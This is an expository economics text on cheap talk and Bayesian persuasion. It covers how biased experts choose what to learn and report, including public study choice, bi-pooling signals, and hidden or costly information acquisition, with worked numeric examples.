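The top two studies fail because an evaluator who learns that the programme fails would still report good news to get his pilot. With beliefs of 0 and 1/3, the mayor is indifferent between cancelling and a pilot after good news, and she could remove his incentive to lie only by always cancelling. With beliefs of 0 and 2/3, she is indifferent between a pilot and a launch after good news. If she launches half the time, an evaluator who knows that the programme fails expects (2 − 2)/2 = 0 from claiming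 that it works, the same as from telling the truth. After bad news she is certain of failure and so not indifferent, which means step 3 doesn't arise. The evaluator's best study leaves beliefs of 0 and 2/3 and gives him a payoff of 0.4.

The evaluator is believable because there is a risk of a launch, which he dislikes. If the mayor always did what the evaluator preferred when she was indifferent, he would be worse off, because his best option would then be to reveal everything and get a payoff of 0.2.

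The study always comes out positive if the programme works, and one time in eight if it fails. If the evaluator could commit to reporting honestly, he would choose a study that gives a false positive half the time and leaves the mayor with a belief of 0 or 1/3. He would get 1.4, and she would be no better off than if she had cancelled at once. When he cannot commit, she gains 0.3. Lyu and Suen prove a general version of this result. If the expert's and the decision-maker's marginal incentives are aligned, and the decision-maker takes the expert's favourite action at moderate beliefs, then for some priors the expert chooses a more informative study than he would with full commitment.

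This equilibrium is demanding, however, because the mayor must launch half the time at a belief of 2/3, where she is indifferent. Her own payoffs give her no reason to choose that proportion, but the expert's incentives depend on it. If she always chose a pilot at that belief, he would always report good news, and if she always launched, his average payoff would fall to zero. Wolitzky's doubts about mixed messages apply here too.

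The founder's best study detects success half the time when the programme works and is otherwise inconclusive. It does not require the mayor to randomize. After an inconclusive result, μ is 1/3 and she runs a pilot, although she is also indifferent at that belief. The founder can break this indifference with a study that detects success 45% of the time. An inconclusive result then leaves μ at 0.355, she strictly prefers a pilot, and his payoff falls only from 2.75 to 2.725.

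The expert chooses a study that misses half of the successes, even though he and the mayor both want a launch if the programme works. If the study detected every success, an inconclusive result would prove failure, and the mayor would cancel. Because the study misses some successes, an inconclusive result leaves the mayor willing to keep the pilot. Lyu and Suen find the same pattern whenever the two players agree on the best action in one state and the expert doesn't prefer that action over too wide a range of beliefs. The best study then sometimes proves that this state has occurred, but it need not do so every time.

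### Between two envelopes

An expert who can also commit to honest reporting faces a simpler problem, which Kamenica and Gentzkow solved graphically. The graph plots his value function against the decision-maker's belief. If a study has two possible results, both honestly reported, his expected payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the points on the curve at the two resulting beliefs. The highest such lines form the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the value function. His payoff under commitment is the height of this envelope at the prior.

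If the expert cares only about the action and not about the state, and can't commit to honesty, every message must give him the same payoff, as in the prosecutor's case. The line joining his payoffs must therefore be flat. Lipnowski and Ravid showed that his best payoff is then the quasiconcave envelope, the highest level he can reach at some belief on each side of the prior. In their example from the first section, where the prior is even odds, a flat line can reach only 1, because no belief on one side of the prior gives him more. With commitment the line can slope, from 1 when one state is certain to 2 when the other has probability three quarters, which gives the 5/3 found in that section.

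Lyu and Suen's expert lies below the concave envelope or on it, but he can end up on either side of the quasiconcave one.

| Expert and prior | Quasiconcave envelope | Best public study | Concave envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Founder, 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Contractor, 0.5 | 2.33 | 0 | 2.33 |

The founder does as well by choosing his study in public as he could with commitment. The contractor gets nothing, although an expert with the same value function who did not care about the state could get 2.33. How well an expert can do therefore depends on his marginal incentives as well as his value function, which is why Lyu and Suen need a search instead of a graph.

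Under Kamenica and Lin's test from the first section, an expert who knows the state gains from commitment if the best experiment under commitment involves chance. The founder's best experiment does, since his study detects success only half the time, so he would gain from binding himself if he already knew the truth. The test needs only the commitment solution, which is much easier to compute than the equilibria of a cheap-talk game. It doesn't measure the size of the gain, though. Kamenica and Lin construct cases in which commitment is very valuable and chance is worth almost nothing, and cases in which the reverse is true.

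Commitment is worthless to the expert if he can simply tell the decision-maker which action he wants and she always complies. From his request, she learns that the state is one of those in which that action is his favourite, and she may be content to comply. If preferences are drawn at random, she complies with a request for any given action with probability 1/n, where n is the number of actions, so she complies with all n requests with probability 1/nⁿ. This gives the one in four and one in 27 in the first section. When there are many states, commitment is almost never worthless for any other reason. She may comply without learning much. For example, if the judge in the prosecutor's case initially thought guilt 70% likely, she would convict everybody on request.

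An expert who chooses his study in public can do at least as well as one who knows the state, because he can choose a study that copies the informed expert's reporting rule. So where Kamenica and Lin find that commitment has no value, choosing the study in public has no value either.

### Studies that blur the middle

With a continuum of states, the expert must also decide which states to group together. In the uniform case with squared losses, he wants the lowest residual variance that credibility allows. The last section gave the best set of intervals for this purpose but did not show whether another kind of experiment could do better.

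Kreutzkamp and Lou (2025), in *Persuasion without ex-post commitment*, show that an expert can be strictly better off with an imperfect signal, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for this. The best signal may use bi-pooling, a structure known from models with full commitment. With linear preferences, a bi-pooling signal is optimal in some cases, and if the expert's preferences are also convex, he needs one to do as well as possible.

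*Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* (2023) gives an example of the structure. The experiment reveals θ exactly if it is below 0.1 or between 0.6 and 0.8, and pools all values above 0.8. If θ is between 0.1 and 0.6, a yes-or-no signal leaves a posterior mean of either 0.2 or 0.4. The average state in that range is 0.35, so the lower mean must occur a quarter of the time. Separating the lowest quarter of the range from the rest would give means of 0.16 and 0.41, which are too far apart, so the signal must separate the states less sharply. It can be noisy, so that some states produce either result. It can also be noiseless, with one result when θ is between 0.1375 and 0.2625 and the other in the rest of the range.

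Blurring what he learns can help an expert with a bias of 0.13. The actions that follow his reports must be at least 0.26 apart, so any two neighbouring intervals must have a combined length of at least 0.52. Four intervals would need a total length of 1.04, which is more than the available length of 1. The best choice is three equal intervals, which leave a residual variance of 1/108, or about 0.0093.

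Suppose the expert learns whether θ is in the bottom 0.22 of the range, the top 0.22 or in between. The mean of θ is 0.11 in the bottom part and 0.89 in the top. If θ is in between, he also tests whether it exceeds 1/2. A perfect test would give means of 0.36 and 0.64, and he would not be credible, because 0.36 is only 0.25 above 0.11. So he uses a test that gives the wrong answer once in 28 times. This moves the two means to 0.37 and 0.63, so all four actions are 0.26 apart and he is credible. The residual variance is 0.0069, a quarter below the lowest possible with intervals alone.

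The errors in the middle make the expert's report there slightly less precise, but they make a fourth message credible, and that gain outweighs the lost precision. He can't do this with intervals, because lengthening one interval to move two means apart always shortens another.

Kreutzkamp shows that if only the posterior mean matters to the players, an expert can always reach his best result by randomizing in fixed proportions between at most two bi-pooling experiments. Experiments made only of intervals are not always best.

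Blurring doesn't extend the range of biases at which advice is possible. If we divide the results of any experiment into a lower group with probability p and an upper group, the average state is at least p/2 in the lower group and at most (1 + p)/2 in the upper group, so the two averages differ by at most 1/2. If the experiment is credible, they must also differ by at least 2b, so no experiment leads to informative advice when the bias is above 1/4.

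Kreutzkamp and Lou use their solution of the uniform case to compare the value of different commitments. In the example with b = 0.13, an expert who knows θ can send only two credible messages, which leave a residual variance of 0.0377. Committing to the blurred study reduces this to 0.0069. If he also committed to honest reporting, he could learn and reveal everything, which would reduce it to zero. The public choice of study therefore achieves at least four fifths of the reduction that full commitment would.

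### When he can look again in private

These results depend on the expert learning nothing beyond the public study. If he could learn more in secret and for free, he would end up as Crawford and Sobel's perfectly informed expert, as with the yes-or-no test and the ten intervals. When secret learning is possible, he will stop at the public study only if he has nothing to gain from knowing more while the decision-maker's responses stay the same.

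The founder's study fails this test. He is honest about an inconclusive result, because μ is then 1/3 and a launch would be too risky. If he secretly finds out whether the programme works, he will ask for a launch every time it does, and his average payoff rises from 2.75 to 3. The mayor will anticipate this, take anything short of a confirmation as proof of failure, and cancel. She then always learns the truth, and he averages 2. He would do better to babble, because she would then run a pilot and he would average 2.5. That is the most a founder who knows the truth can get, and it is 0.25 less than he would average from the study if he could not learn more in secret.

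Losing the founder's public study hurts the mayor if he would babble instead, but not if he would tell her everything. She gets 0.75 from the study, 0.5 if he babbles and 1.5 if he tells her everything. Lyu and Suen assume that the players reach the equilibrium the expert likes best, which here is babbling, so she loses as well. But she would prefer a founder who knew everything if she could be sure he would tell her.

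*Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about an art seller whose piece may be an original, a nearly undetectable fake, or a fake that an expert would easily spot. Both seller and buyer can be better off when the seller knows less than everything about the piece, and whenever the seller gains from this, so does the buyer.

The evaluator's study passes. When the programme fails, he expects 0 whether he says so or claims that it works, so an evaluator who knows the truth is willing to claim success one time in eight, the false positive rate of his study. When the programme works, he always says so. The mayor's beliefs and actions are the same as before, and the evaluator still gets 0.4. The same holds for any expert who cares only about the action. All his messages give him the same payoff, so he gains nothing from knowing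 more, and hiding the study changes nothing.

An expert who can't avoid knowing the state can sometimes use a mediator. Lyu and Suen compare their model with one by Andrés Salamanca, in which an informed expert reports to a mediator who has committed to a noisy rule for passing the report on. Suppose the founder knows the truth, and the mediator passes on half of his reports of success and replaces all other reports with "inconclusive". The founder then has no reason to lie. If the programme works, reporting success gives him an even chance of a launch or a pilot, which is worth 3.5 to him, while reporting failure leads to a pilot, which is worth 3. If the programme fails, a false report of success is worth 0 to him and the truth is worth 2. The mayor gets the same information as she would from his public study. Lyu and Suen show that, with two states, a mediator is always at least as good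 for the expert as the best public study, because the expert only has to be willing to tell the mediator the truth.

Secret learning does less harm when the expert can prove what he finds. Arieli and Stewart describe a corporation that wants a regulator to approve an infrastructure project and privately commissions studies of the project's economic and environmental effects. Under the condition described in the first section, the corporation can do as well by showing only the studies it likes as it would by committing to run a single study and report it in full. The founder can't do this because he can't prove what he reports.

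But a second look is worth 1/3 to the expert. After an inconclusive result, there is a one in three chance that the programme works, and if it does, he gains 1 more from a launch than from a pilot. If a second look costs more than 1/3, he will not take it, and the mayor can believe his first report even though she can't see whether he looked again.

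## Costly learning that the decision-maker cannot observe

The founder is believable when a second look would cost him more than he could gain from it. Costly learning can therefore partly replace a public protocol. Pei studies an expert who chooses privately what to learn and is restrained only by cost, which rises as the study gets more detailed. In Pei's illustration, an investment banker advises a chief executive on buying a firm. The banker knows little about the firm's value until his research team has looked into it, and the executive sees neither the team's instructions nor its findings.

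An expert who can learn in secret for free passes on only part of what he knows. Pei shows that when secret learning is costly, the expert passes on everything he learns.

### Why he keeps nothing back

Pei's expert divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and learns which cell the true state is in. One such partition is coarser than another if it merges some of the other's cells and leaves the rest alone. Pei makes two assumptions:

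1. If the expert can buy a partition, he can also buy any coarser one.
2. The coarser partition costs strictly less.

Pei calls these conditions richness and monotonicity. The result requires almost no other assumptions. The state can have several dimensions, and the expert's interests can differ from the decision-maker's in any way.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose that in equilibrium the banker's team sorts the firm into one of five value bands, and the banker says "buy" for either of the top two. By the first assumption, he could instead have ordered a study that doesn't separate those two bands. "Buy" would still be his best message for the merged band, because it was best for both original bands. The executive would not know that the study had changed, so he would respond to "buy" as before. The banker would get the same result in every state and, by the second assumption, pay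 less. So the five-band study was not his best choice, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

In equilibrium, then, each message can come from only one finding. The decision-maker works out the finding from the message. She and the expert started with the same beliefs, so they end with the same beliefs. Pei calls this full communication.

The argument also rules out equilibria in which the expert sends different messages after two findings but some message would be a best choice after both. He could merge the two findings and always send that message. So an expert who pays for hidden learning must strictly prefer a different message after each finding, and no equilibrium can rely on him telling the truth when he is indifferent.

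The evaluator from the last section shows how much this matters. His best public study moved the mayor's belief in the programme to either 0 or 2/3, and after good news she chose a pilot or a launch with equal probability. If learning is free, hiding this study changes nothing. But suppose it costs a small fee. He can skip it and simply announce good news. At the initial belief of 0.2, a pilot is worth 2.2 to him and a launch −1.4, so he averages 0.4, exactly what the study gave him before the fee. He will skip it, and the mayor will stop listening. (His study was noisy and Pei's are not, but the saving works the same way.)

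Likewise, every expert who cares only about the action, not the state, learns nothing. All his messages are equally good for him whatever he finds out, so no finding justifies the cost of learning. When learning is free, such an expert can sometimes give useful advice, as in the example from Lipnowski and Ravid where either message was worth 1 to him. He cannot do so if learning is hidden and has any cost.

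*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide alone and whose information costs are proportional to how much information they receive. For them, an optimal plan never has two distinct signals leading to the same action. Pei's expert economizes on information in the same way, except that he chooses messages and someone else decides how to act on them.

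Pei adds two easily overlooked conditions, and many real advisers fail one of them. The expert must have no private information at the start, because he can't save money by declining to learn what he already knows. He must also have no other use for the information he gathers. A bank that trades on its own account, for example, may want all five value bands for its traders, and its advisers could then know things they have reason to keep from clients.

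### Where full communication breaks down

Suppose a data vendor sells only a complete report, which reveals θ exactly and costs 0.05. The state is uniform, losses are squared and the expert's bias is 1/20. If the decision-maker expects the expert to buy the report, she responds as in the three-message equilibrium of the first section, with actions of 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15. Without the report, the best of these actions for him is 11/15, which gives him an expected loss of 0.117. With it, his expected loss is 0.018 plus the price, or 0.068. So he buys the report, but he tells her only which of three intervals contains θ and withholds the rest. He would have preferred a cheaper report that gave only the interval, but the vendor doesn't sell one, so the first assumption fails.

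Some kinds of research inherently limit what an expert can choose to learn. In the model of Argenziano and colleagues, the expert learns by repeating a trial, and can run fewer trials but can't choose to get a blurred version of the results of many.

Full communication can also fail when the expert randomizes over what to learn. Pei's proof covers only experts who settle on one study. Suppose a reporter can check a tip at a cost of 1/4, and the tip is equally likely to be true or false. Printing a true tip is worth 1 to both the reporter and his editor, printing a false one is worth −1 to him and −3 to her, and not printing is worth 0 to both. The editor is willing to print only if she is at least 75% sure the tip is true.

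In one equilibrium, the reporter checks two thirds of tips and vouches for those that turn out to be true. He vouches for the rest without checking. He therefore vouches for every true tip and a third of the false ones. Since half of all tips are true, three quarters of those he vouches for are true, which leaves the editor indifferent, and she prints half of them. If he checks a tip, he has a 1/2 chance of finding it true and then a 1/2 chance of seeing it in print, which just covers the cost of checking. If he vouches for an unchecked tip, his expected gains and losses cancel out. Both options have an expected payoff of zero, so he is willing to mix between them. Their beliefs differ when he vouches for a tip, because she is 75% sure that it is true, while he is either certain or only 50% sure.

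Pei shows that a weaker property still holds: within any single study, the expert never sends the same message after two different findings. The reporter who has checked a tip always tells the editor what he found, but she can't tell whether he checked. The reporter and editor also have an equilibrium in which he checks every tip and withholds nothing, and she prints everything he vouches for.

The proof depends most on the learning being hidden. The executive kept responding to "buy" as before only because he had not seen the banker merge two value bands. If the decision-maker can see the study, she may respond differently to a cheaper one, so the expert may pay for detail he will never use.

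The expert with a bias of 1/20 who learns which of eleven equal intervals contains θ can credibly report only four groups of intervals. Suppose this study costs 0.05 and a study that identifies only the group costs 0.04. If he publicly chooses the more expensive study, the decision-maker listens to him, and his loss is 0.010 from imprecision plus 0.05 for the study, or 0.060, leaving out b², which no study affects. Suppose she would ignore him after any other choice, which is possible in equilibrium because babbling is always an equilibrium of the advice stage. His loss would then be 0.083 + 0.04 = 0.123 with the cheaper study and 0.083 with no study. He therefore chooses the eleven-interval study, even though it costs 0.01 more and he never reports the extra detail.

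This equilibrium is wasteful. If he switched to the cheaper study and she believed the four reports, she would be just as well informed and he would save 0.01. Kreutzkamp examines costly learning that the decision-maker observes, and sets aside wasteful equilibria like this one. In efficient equilibria, the expert generally reveals everything he has learned. Kreutzkamp calls this a version of the recommendation principle, because each message amounts to recommending an action, and the expert has learned only what he needs to choose which action to recommend.

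The two results reach similar conclusions under different conditions. Pei's holds in every equilibrium in which the expert settles on one study, because the decision-maker cannot react to what she does not observe. Kreutzkamp's holds in efficient equilibria and allows noisy experiments, which Pei excludes. Kreutzkamp also shows that efficient equilibria exist under general conditions.

### The price of a finer partition

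Full communication leaves open how much there is to communicate. To answer that, Pei returns to the uniform state and squared losses, with a bias b between 0 and 1/4, and gives learning a particular cost. A partition into cells of lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on costs

c(1 − Σℓ³),

where c is a positive number. A single cell covering everything costs nothing. Merging two cells always raises the sum of the cubes, so coarser partitions are cheaper, as the second assumption requires.

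For intervals, learning reduces the residual variance from 1/12 to Σℓ³/12, and the cost is exactly 12c times that reduction. Each unit of variance removed is worth one unit to the decision-maker, and also to the expert if her action follows his advice. So 12c is the ratio of the information's cost to its value. The cost is half the value when c is 1/24 and equals it when c is 1/12.

In equilibrium, every cell of the expert's partition is an interval. The cost of learning depends on the size of each cell, not on which states it contains. If the expert recommended the higher action in some low states and the lower action in some high states, he could swap equal-sized sets of these states without changing the cost, and his recommendations would match the state better.

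To find the lengths, take two neighbouring intervals that meet at a cut point t, the lower of length p and the upper of length q. The decision-maker responds with the midpoints, t − p/2 and t + q/2. Suppose the expert secretly moves the cut up a little. For a thin slice of states at t, he now gets the lower action instead of the higher one. His loss there changes from (q/2 − b)² to (p/2 + b)², so per unit of movement he gains

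(q/2 − b)² − (p/2 + b)² = ½(p + q) · [½(q − p) − 2b].

The move also changes the price of the study. The derivative of the cost is

3c(q² − p²) = 3c(q − p)(p + q).

At his best cut point, the gain equals the extra cost. Dividing both by ½(p + q) gives ½(q − p) − 2b = 6c(q − p), and therefore

q − p = 4b/(1 − 12c).

With c = 0, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, as in Crawford and Sobel. A small cost makes the difference larger. But when c is above 1/12, each interval is shorter than the one below it, so the high recommendations are more precise than the low ones.

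Pei's second proposition is that equilibria with lengthening intervals exist exactly when c is below (1 − 4b)/12, and those with shortening intervals exactly when c is above (1 + 4b)/12 and at most 1/6. For any other cost, the advice carries no information. Pei reports that the reversal from lengthening to shortening intervals also occurs under a broader class of costs, which includes the entropy measure common in information economics.

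### Two messages at a bias of 1/16

With b = 1/16, 4b is 1/4, and the cut between two intervals lies at ½ − (1/8)/(1 − 12c). The table lists the two-interval equilibria. (The expert can sustain a third interval at this bias only if c is below 1/48.)

| Cost c | Cut point | Her actions | Residual variance | Worth of the information | What he pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 3/16, 11/16 | 0.025 | 0.059 | 0 |
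| 1/24 | 1/4 | 1/8, 5/8 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 1/16 to 5/48 | none | 1/2 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 3/4 | 3/8, 7/8 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| 1/6 | 5/8 | 5/16, 13/16 | 0.025 | 0.059 | 0.117 |

The expert is biased upward and would like to say "high" more often, so he always wants to move the cut down. The effect of the learning cost on this temptation depends on where the cut is. For a given number of intervals, learning costs most when the intervals are equal in length, so a cut in the middle costs the most and a cut near either end costs little.

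When the cut is below 1/2, lowering it reduces the cost of the study. Suppose c is 1/24 and the decision-maker expects a cut at 3/8, as when learning is free. The expert will secretly cut at 1/3 instead, because the study then costs less and he can say "high" more often. She foresees this and lowers the action she takes after each report, so he cuts lower still, and the process settles at 1/4. The cost makes the advice worse both because he puts less effort into the study, as expected, and because the saving adds to his bias.

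When the cut is above 1/2, moving it down makes the two intervals more equal and so raises the cost of learning, which now works against the bias. Pei describes this as a kind of commitment, because an expert who is tempted to say "high" too often finds the study that would let him do it selectively too costly. At c = 1/8 the cut stays at 3/4. A "high" report then means that θ is in the top quarter of the range, which leaves a variance of only 0.005, while "low" covers the other three quarters and leaves 0.047. At c = 1/24 the "low" report is the precise one, and the average residual variance is the same.

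How much a client should trust an enthusiastic recommendation therefore depends on what research costs the adviser. A biased adviser's enthusiasm tells her little when research is cheap, but it can be his most informative message when research is expensive.

### Why moderate costs silence the expert

When c is between 1/16 and 5/48, the expert learns nothing and gives the decision-maker no useful advice, although advice is possible at both lower and higher costs. The reason is easiest to see at the midpoint, c = 1/12.

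Let x be the distance of the cut below the middle of the range (negative if the cut is above it). If she responds to the cut he actually uses, raising it slightly gains him x/2 − b per unit and adds 6cx per unit to his learning cost. At c = 1/12 the added cost is x/2, so his net gain is −b for every x. Wherever she expects the cut to be, he therefore prefers a slightly lower one, and the only equilibrium is a cut at 0, which means he does not study at all.

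At costs slightly below 1/12, the loss of precision from moving the cut down only just outweighs the saving. The difference could offset the bias only if the cut were further below the middle than the range allows. At costs slightly above 1/12, the expert has some reason to leave a cut above the middle where it is. This incentive is strongest for cuts close to 1, where it equals 3c − 1/4, and it reaches the bias of 1/16 only at c = 5/48.

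The gap is 2b/3 wide, so it is narrow for a nearly impartial expert. As b approaches 1/4, the gap fills the whole range from 0 to 1/6, and above 1/4 advice is uninformative at any cost. In an earlier project, which the paper with Suen superseded, Lyu found that when learning is free but the decision-maker can't observe it, an informative equilibrium exists exactly when one exists with a perfectly informed expert. This equivalence fails when learning is costly, because a perfectly informed expert with a bias of 1/16 could give useful advice, but the expert in the gap gives none.

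Hidden learning is to blame for much of the gap. His total loss, including the cost of the study, is

b² + c + (1 − 12c)V,

where V is the residual variance. When c is below 1/12, he wants V to be as low as possible, just as she does. If she could see his study and c were 0.07, he could choose eight equal intervals. He would report them honestly, since neighbouring pairs have a combined length of 1/4, which is exactly 4b, and V would be 0.0013. When she can't see it, V is 0.083.

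### Paying more than the information is worth

At c = 1/8, the expert's study costs him 9/128 (about 0.070) and lowers the residual variance by 3/64 (about 0.047), so the cost is 1.5 times the information's value to him by the usual measure. In general, the ratio of cost to value is 12c. Pei's shortening intervals occur only when c is above 1/12, so the cost exceeds the value in every one of these equilibria.

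He studies because the decision-maker can't see whether he has, so either way she will choose 3/8 if he reports "low" and 7/8 if he reports "high". Without the study, his preferred action is 9/16 on average. The nearer action is 3/8, which is 3/16 away, so his expected loss is 1/12 + (3/16)², or 0.1185. With the study, his expected loss is 0.1107, made up of 0.0365 from imprecision, 0.0039 from the bias and 0.0703 for the fee. Studying therefore saves him 0.0078. If she could see that he had skipped the study, she would choose 1/2 and his expected loss would be 1/12 + b², or 0.0872, so he would be better off skipping it.

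Above c = 1/6, the expert no longer has even this reason to study. Once the decision-maker's two actions are fixed, the expert's payoff is a quadratic function of the cut, because the cubic terms in θ cancel. When c is below 1/6, the quadratic curves downward, and he has no reason to move away from its peak. At 1/6 it is flat, so every cut, including none, gives him the same payoff. Above 1/6 it curves upward, so he does best at an extreme, where he does not study.

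Before learning anything, the expert would rather be ignored. At c = 1/8, babbling would leave him better off by 0.023 and the decision-maker worse off by 0.047, so she would want the informative equilibrium. The usual reason for expecting the finest equilibrium, that both players prefer it in advance, therefore does not apply here. Under Lyu and Suen's convention, the players reach the equilibrium the expert likes best. That would be babbling at every cost above 1/12, so the reversal would never appear.

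Another reason to doubt that people would end up in these equilibria is that the expert could say he has not looked. If the decision-maker believed him and chose 1/2, he would always skip the study and say so. The equilibrium survives only because she treats this remark as if it meant "low" or "high". This is allowed because the expert never makes the remark in equilibrium, but it is odd, since an expert who had not looked would have every reason to say so.

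The other reason is that small mistakes in her expectation grow when c is 1/8. If she expects a cut at s, his best hidden choice is 2s − 3/4, which matches her expectation only at s = 3/4. If she expects 0.70, he cuts at 0.65. Once she expects 0.65, he cuts at 0.55, then at 0.35, and then he stops studying. If she starts by expecting 0.80, he cuts at 0.85, then at 0.95, and then stops studying. When c is 1/24, his best choice is (2/3)s + 1/12, and any mistake shrinks by a third each round as the cut approaches 1/4. In general, mistakes grow when c is above 1/12 and shrink when it is below.

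Pei's low-cost result is the more robust of the two, because both players prefer those equilibria to babbling and return to them after a mistake. The reversal shows that costly learning can make strong recommendations the precise ones, but a decision-maker would benefit only if their expectations were very exact.

### Full communication without full information

An expert who reports everything he knows may still know very little. With a bias of b = 1/16 and a tiny cost of learning, he learns at most which of three intervals contains θ, with lengths close to 1/12, 4/12 and 7/12, and reports it honestly. Crawford and Sobel's expert knows θ exactly but reports only the same three intervals, so the decision-maker makes the same decisions in both cases, with the same residual variance of 0.020. Pei concludes that a conflict of interest never leads the expert to withhold information. The conflict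 still harms the decision-maker as much as in Crawford and Sobel's game, because the expert doesn't learn what he could not credibly report.

In Escudé's model of partly verifiable advice, too, the decision-maker can hear everything the expert has learned and still know only part of the state. The expert never misreports, but his ability to do so affects what he chooses to learn, because he looks only for findings that he can credibly distinguish from less favorable ones.

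This makes the harm hard to detect after the fact. An executive who obtained all of the banker's files would find that every conclusion in them had reached him. The only sign of the conflict of interest would be the questions that the team never asked. With b = 1/16 and c = 1/24, information is worth twice its cost to the banker, so he would keep refining the study if he had to hand over the team's findings unaltered. Because he can say what he likes, he asks only whether the firm is in the bottom quarter of the range, and he reports the answer truthfully.

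## How much effort an expert puts into learning

The banker in the last section could ask any question he liked, but many experts choose only how much work to put into a question that somebody else has set. A pollster estimating support for a new tax can interview ten people or a thousand, but has to ask them all the same question. Argenziano and colleagues study this kind of expert. They find that a decision-maker can be better informed by taking biased advice than by doing the research herself, even if the expert is no more efficient at research, because the expert may do more of it than she would have done.

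Pei's result that an expert passes on everything he pays to learn does not apply to a pollster, who can't save money by merging two findings into one. He can save money only by interviewing fewer people, which makes all his findings less precise.

### Learning by trials

In the model, the expert buys n trials at a price of c each. He fixes the number at the start and sees all the results at once. This assumes that reopening a study would cost too much. Each trial succeeds with probability θ. For the pollster, θ is the share of voters who support the tax, and a success is an interview with a supporter. As before, θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, losses are squared, and the expert has a bias of b.

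Before the trials, every number of successes from 0 to n is equally likely. After k successes, the posterior mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. The mean is 1/2 with no trials, and a single trial moves it to 2/3 after a success or 1/3 after a failure.

The possible posterior means are equally likely and 1/(n + 2) apart, so their variance is n/(12(n + 2)). The variance of θ is 1/12 at the start, and the residual variance is whatever the posterior mean leaves unexplained:

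1/12 − n/(12(n + 2)) = 1/(6(n + 2)).

This is 1/12 with no trials, 1/18 with one and 1/24 with two. The first trial reduces it by 1/36, the second by 1/72 and the third by only 1/120.

Honest reporting again requires neighbouring actions to be at least 2b apart. The posterior means are 1/(n + 2) apart, so the expert reports everything he finds if b(n + 2) ≤ 1/2. An expert with a bias of 1/20 therefore reports honestly on up to eight trials. If he runs a ninth, he has to sort his ten possible results into groups, each larger than the one below it, and the best he can do is groups of one, two, three and four results. The residual variance rises from 0.0167 with eight trials to 0.0213 with nine. It rose similarly in an earlier section when the expert learned which of eleven intervals, rather than ten, contained θ.

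Limiting an expert to a few trials helps much less than limiting him to intervals did. Knowing which of ten intervals contained θ left a residual variance of 0.0008 at this bias, while eight honest trials leave 0.0167, slightly worse than the 0.0159 left by an expert who knows θ exactly. Having few trials keeps the expert honest, but also leaves him unsure about large differences in θ he could have reported honestly. Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov (2011), in *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, computed the best equilibrium for up to 3,000 trials and found that extra trials sometimes help and sometimes hurt. For a large set of biases, an expert who knew θ exactly gave better advice than one with any limited number of trials. So if trials lead to better advice than direct learning, the improvement has to come from how much work the expert does.

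### What she would do alone

A decision-maker who learns directly buys trials as long as each one removes more variance than it costs. The nth trial removes 1/(6(n + 1)(n + 2)). If a trial costs 1/100, the second is worth buying, since 1/72 is more than 1/100, but the third is not, since 1/120 is less. She buys two. In general, she buys

n* = ½(√(1 + 2/(3c)) − 3), rounded down.

With two trials, her expected loss is 1/24 from imprecision plus 2/100 for the trials, or 0.062 in all.

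An expert who pays for the trials himself and reports the results honestly has the same loss as the decision maker would have if she paid for them, plus b². Since b² doesn't depend on the number of trials, he would also choose two. She would like him to run more, because she benefits from them without paying.

### When she can see how hard he worked

Under overt learning, the decision-maker sees how many trials the expert ran but not the results. She can threaten to ignore an expert who runs fewer trials than she wants. The threat is credible because babbling, where the advice is uninformative and she ignores it, is always an equilibrium of the advice stage.

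Suppose she listens only if he runs n trials. If he does so and reports honestly, his loss is 1/(6(n + 2)) + cn, leaving out b². If he runs none, she chooses 1/2 and his loss is 1/12. The trials reduce the imprecision by n/(12(n + 2)) and cost cn, so he complies if

n + 2 ≤ 1/(12c).

When c is 1/100, the right-hand side is 8.33, and he will run up to six trials. The table shows how each number of trials affects the two of them at this value of c.

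| Trials | Largest bias at which he reports everything | Her loss | His loss, including the trials but not b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 0.0556 | 0.0656 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.0417 | 0.0617 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 0.0333 | 0.0633 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 0.0278 | 0.0678 |
| 5 | 1/14 | 0.0238 | 0.0738 |
| 6 | 1/16 | 0.0208 | 0.0808 |
| 7 | 1/18 | 0.0185 | 0.0885 |

With six trials, the decision maker's loss is 1/48, half of the 1/24 that two trials would leave, without any effort on her part. The expert reports all six trials in full only if his bias is at most 1/16. His own loss is 0.0808, only slightly below the 0.0833 he would have if he did nothing and was ignored.

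The threat works because the first two trials are worth more to the expert than they cost, which makes up for his loss on the later ones. A decision-maker who runs her own trials stops when the next one is not worth its cost. The expert must choose between all the trials and none, so he will continue until his losses on the later trials use up his gain from the early ones.

Argenziano and colleagues prove that an equilibrium more precise than direct learning exists if c is at most about 0.018 and b is at most 1/(√(1 + 2/(3c)) + 3), which is 0.089 when c is 1/100. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For an expert with almost no bias, the inequality above shows that the threat can produce an extra trial at any cost per trial up to 1/48. Between 1/48 and 1/36, the decision maker would run one trial herself and can't get the expert to run more than one. In numerical calculations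 covering up to 100 trials, decisions based on advice were more precise than those based on direct learning over a broad range of costs and biases, including cases in which the expert reported only part of what he found.

Some institutions already disregard experts who have learned too little. Argenziano and colleagues point to the American rules of evidence, which admit an expert's testimony only if it rests on "sufficient facts or data". A judge who finds that an expert has not met this standard typically disqualifies him altogether, even from testifying about the little he knows. They also mention customers who deal only with top-rated financial advisers, and hiring committees that disregard short reference letters.

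### Whether the threat is believable

It would be odd for the decision-maker to ignore an expert who has clearly done some work, even though doing so is an equilibrium response. Bijkerk, Delfgaauw and colleagues (2018) formalize this objection in *Need to Know?*. They model an executive who buys information about a business opportunity, such as opening restaurants abroad, and then reports on it publicly to a colleague and to outsiders. Everyone sees how much information she bought. Bijkerk and colleagues then apply forward induction, which requires people to interpret an earlier choice as sensible wherever they can. Nobody would pay for information expecting to be ignored, so an executive who has paid for it must expect people to listen. They conclude that babbling is no longer a credible threat under this test.

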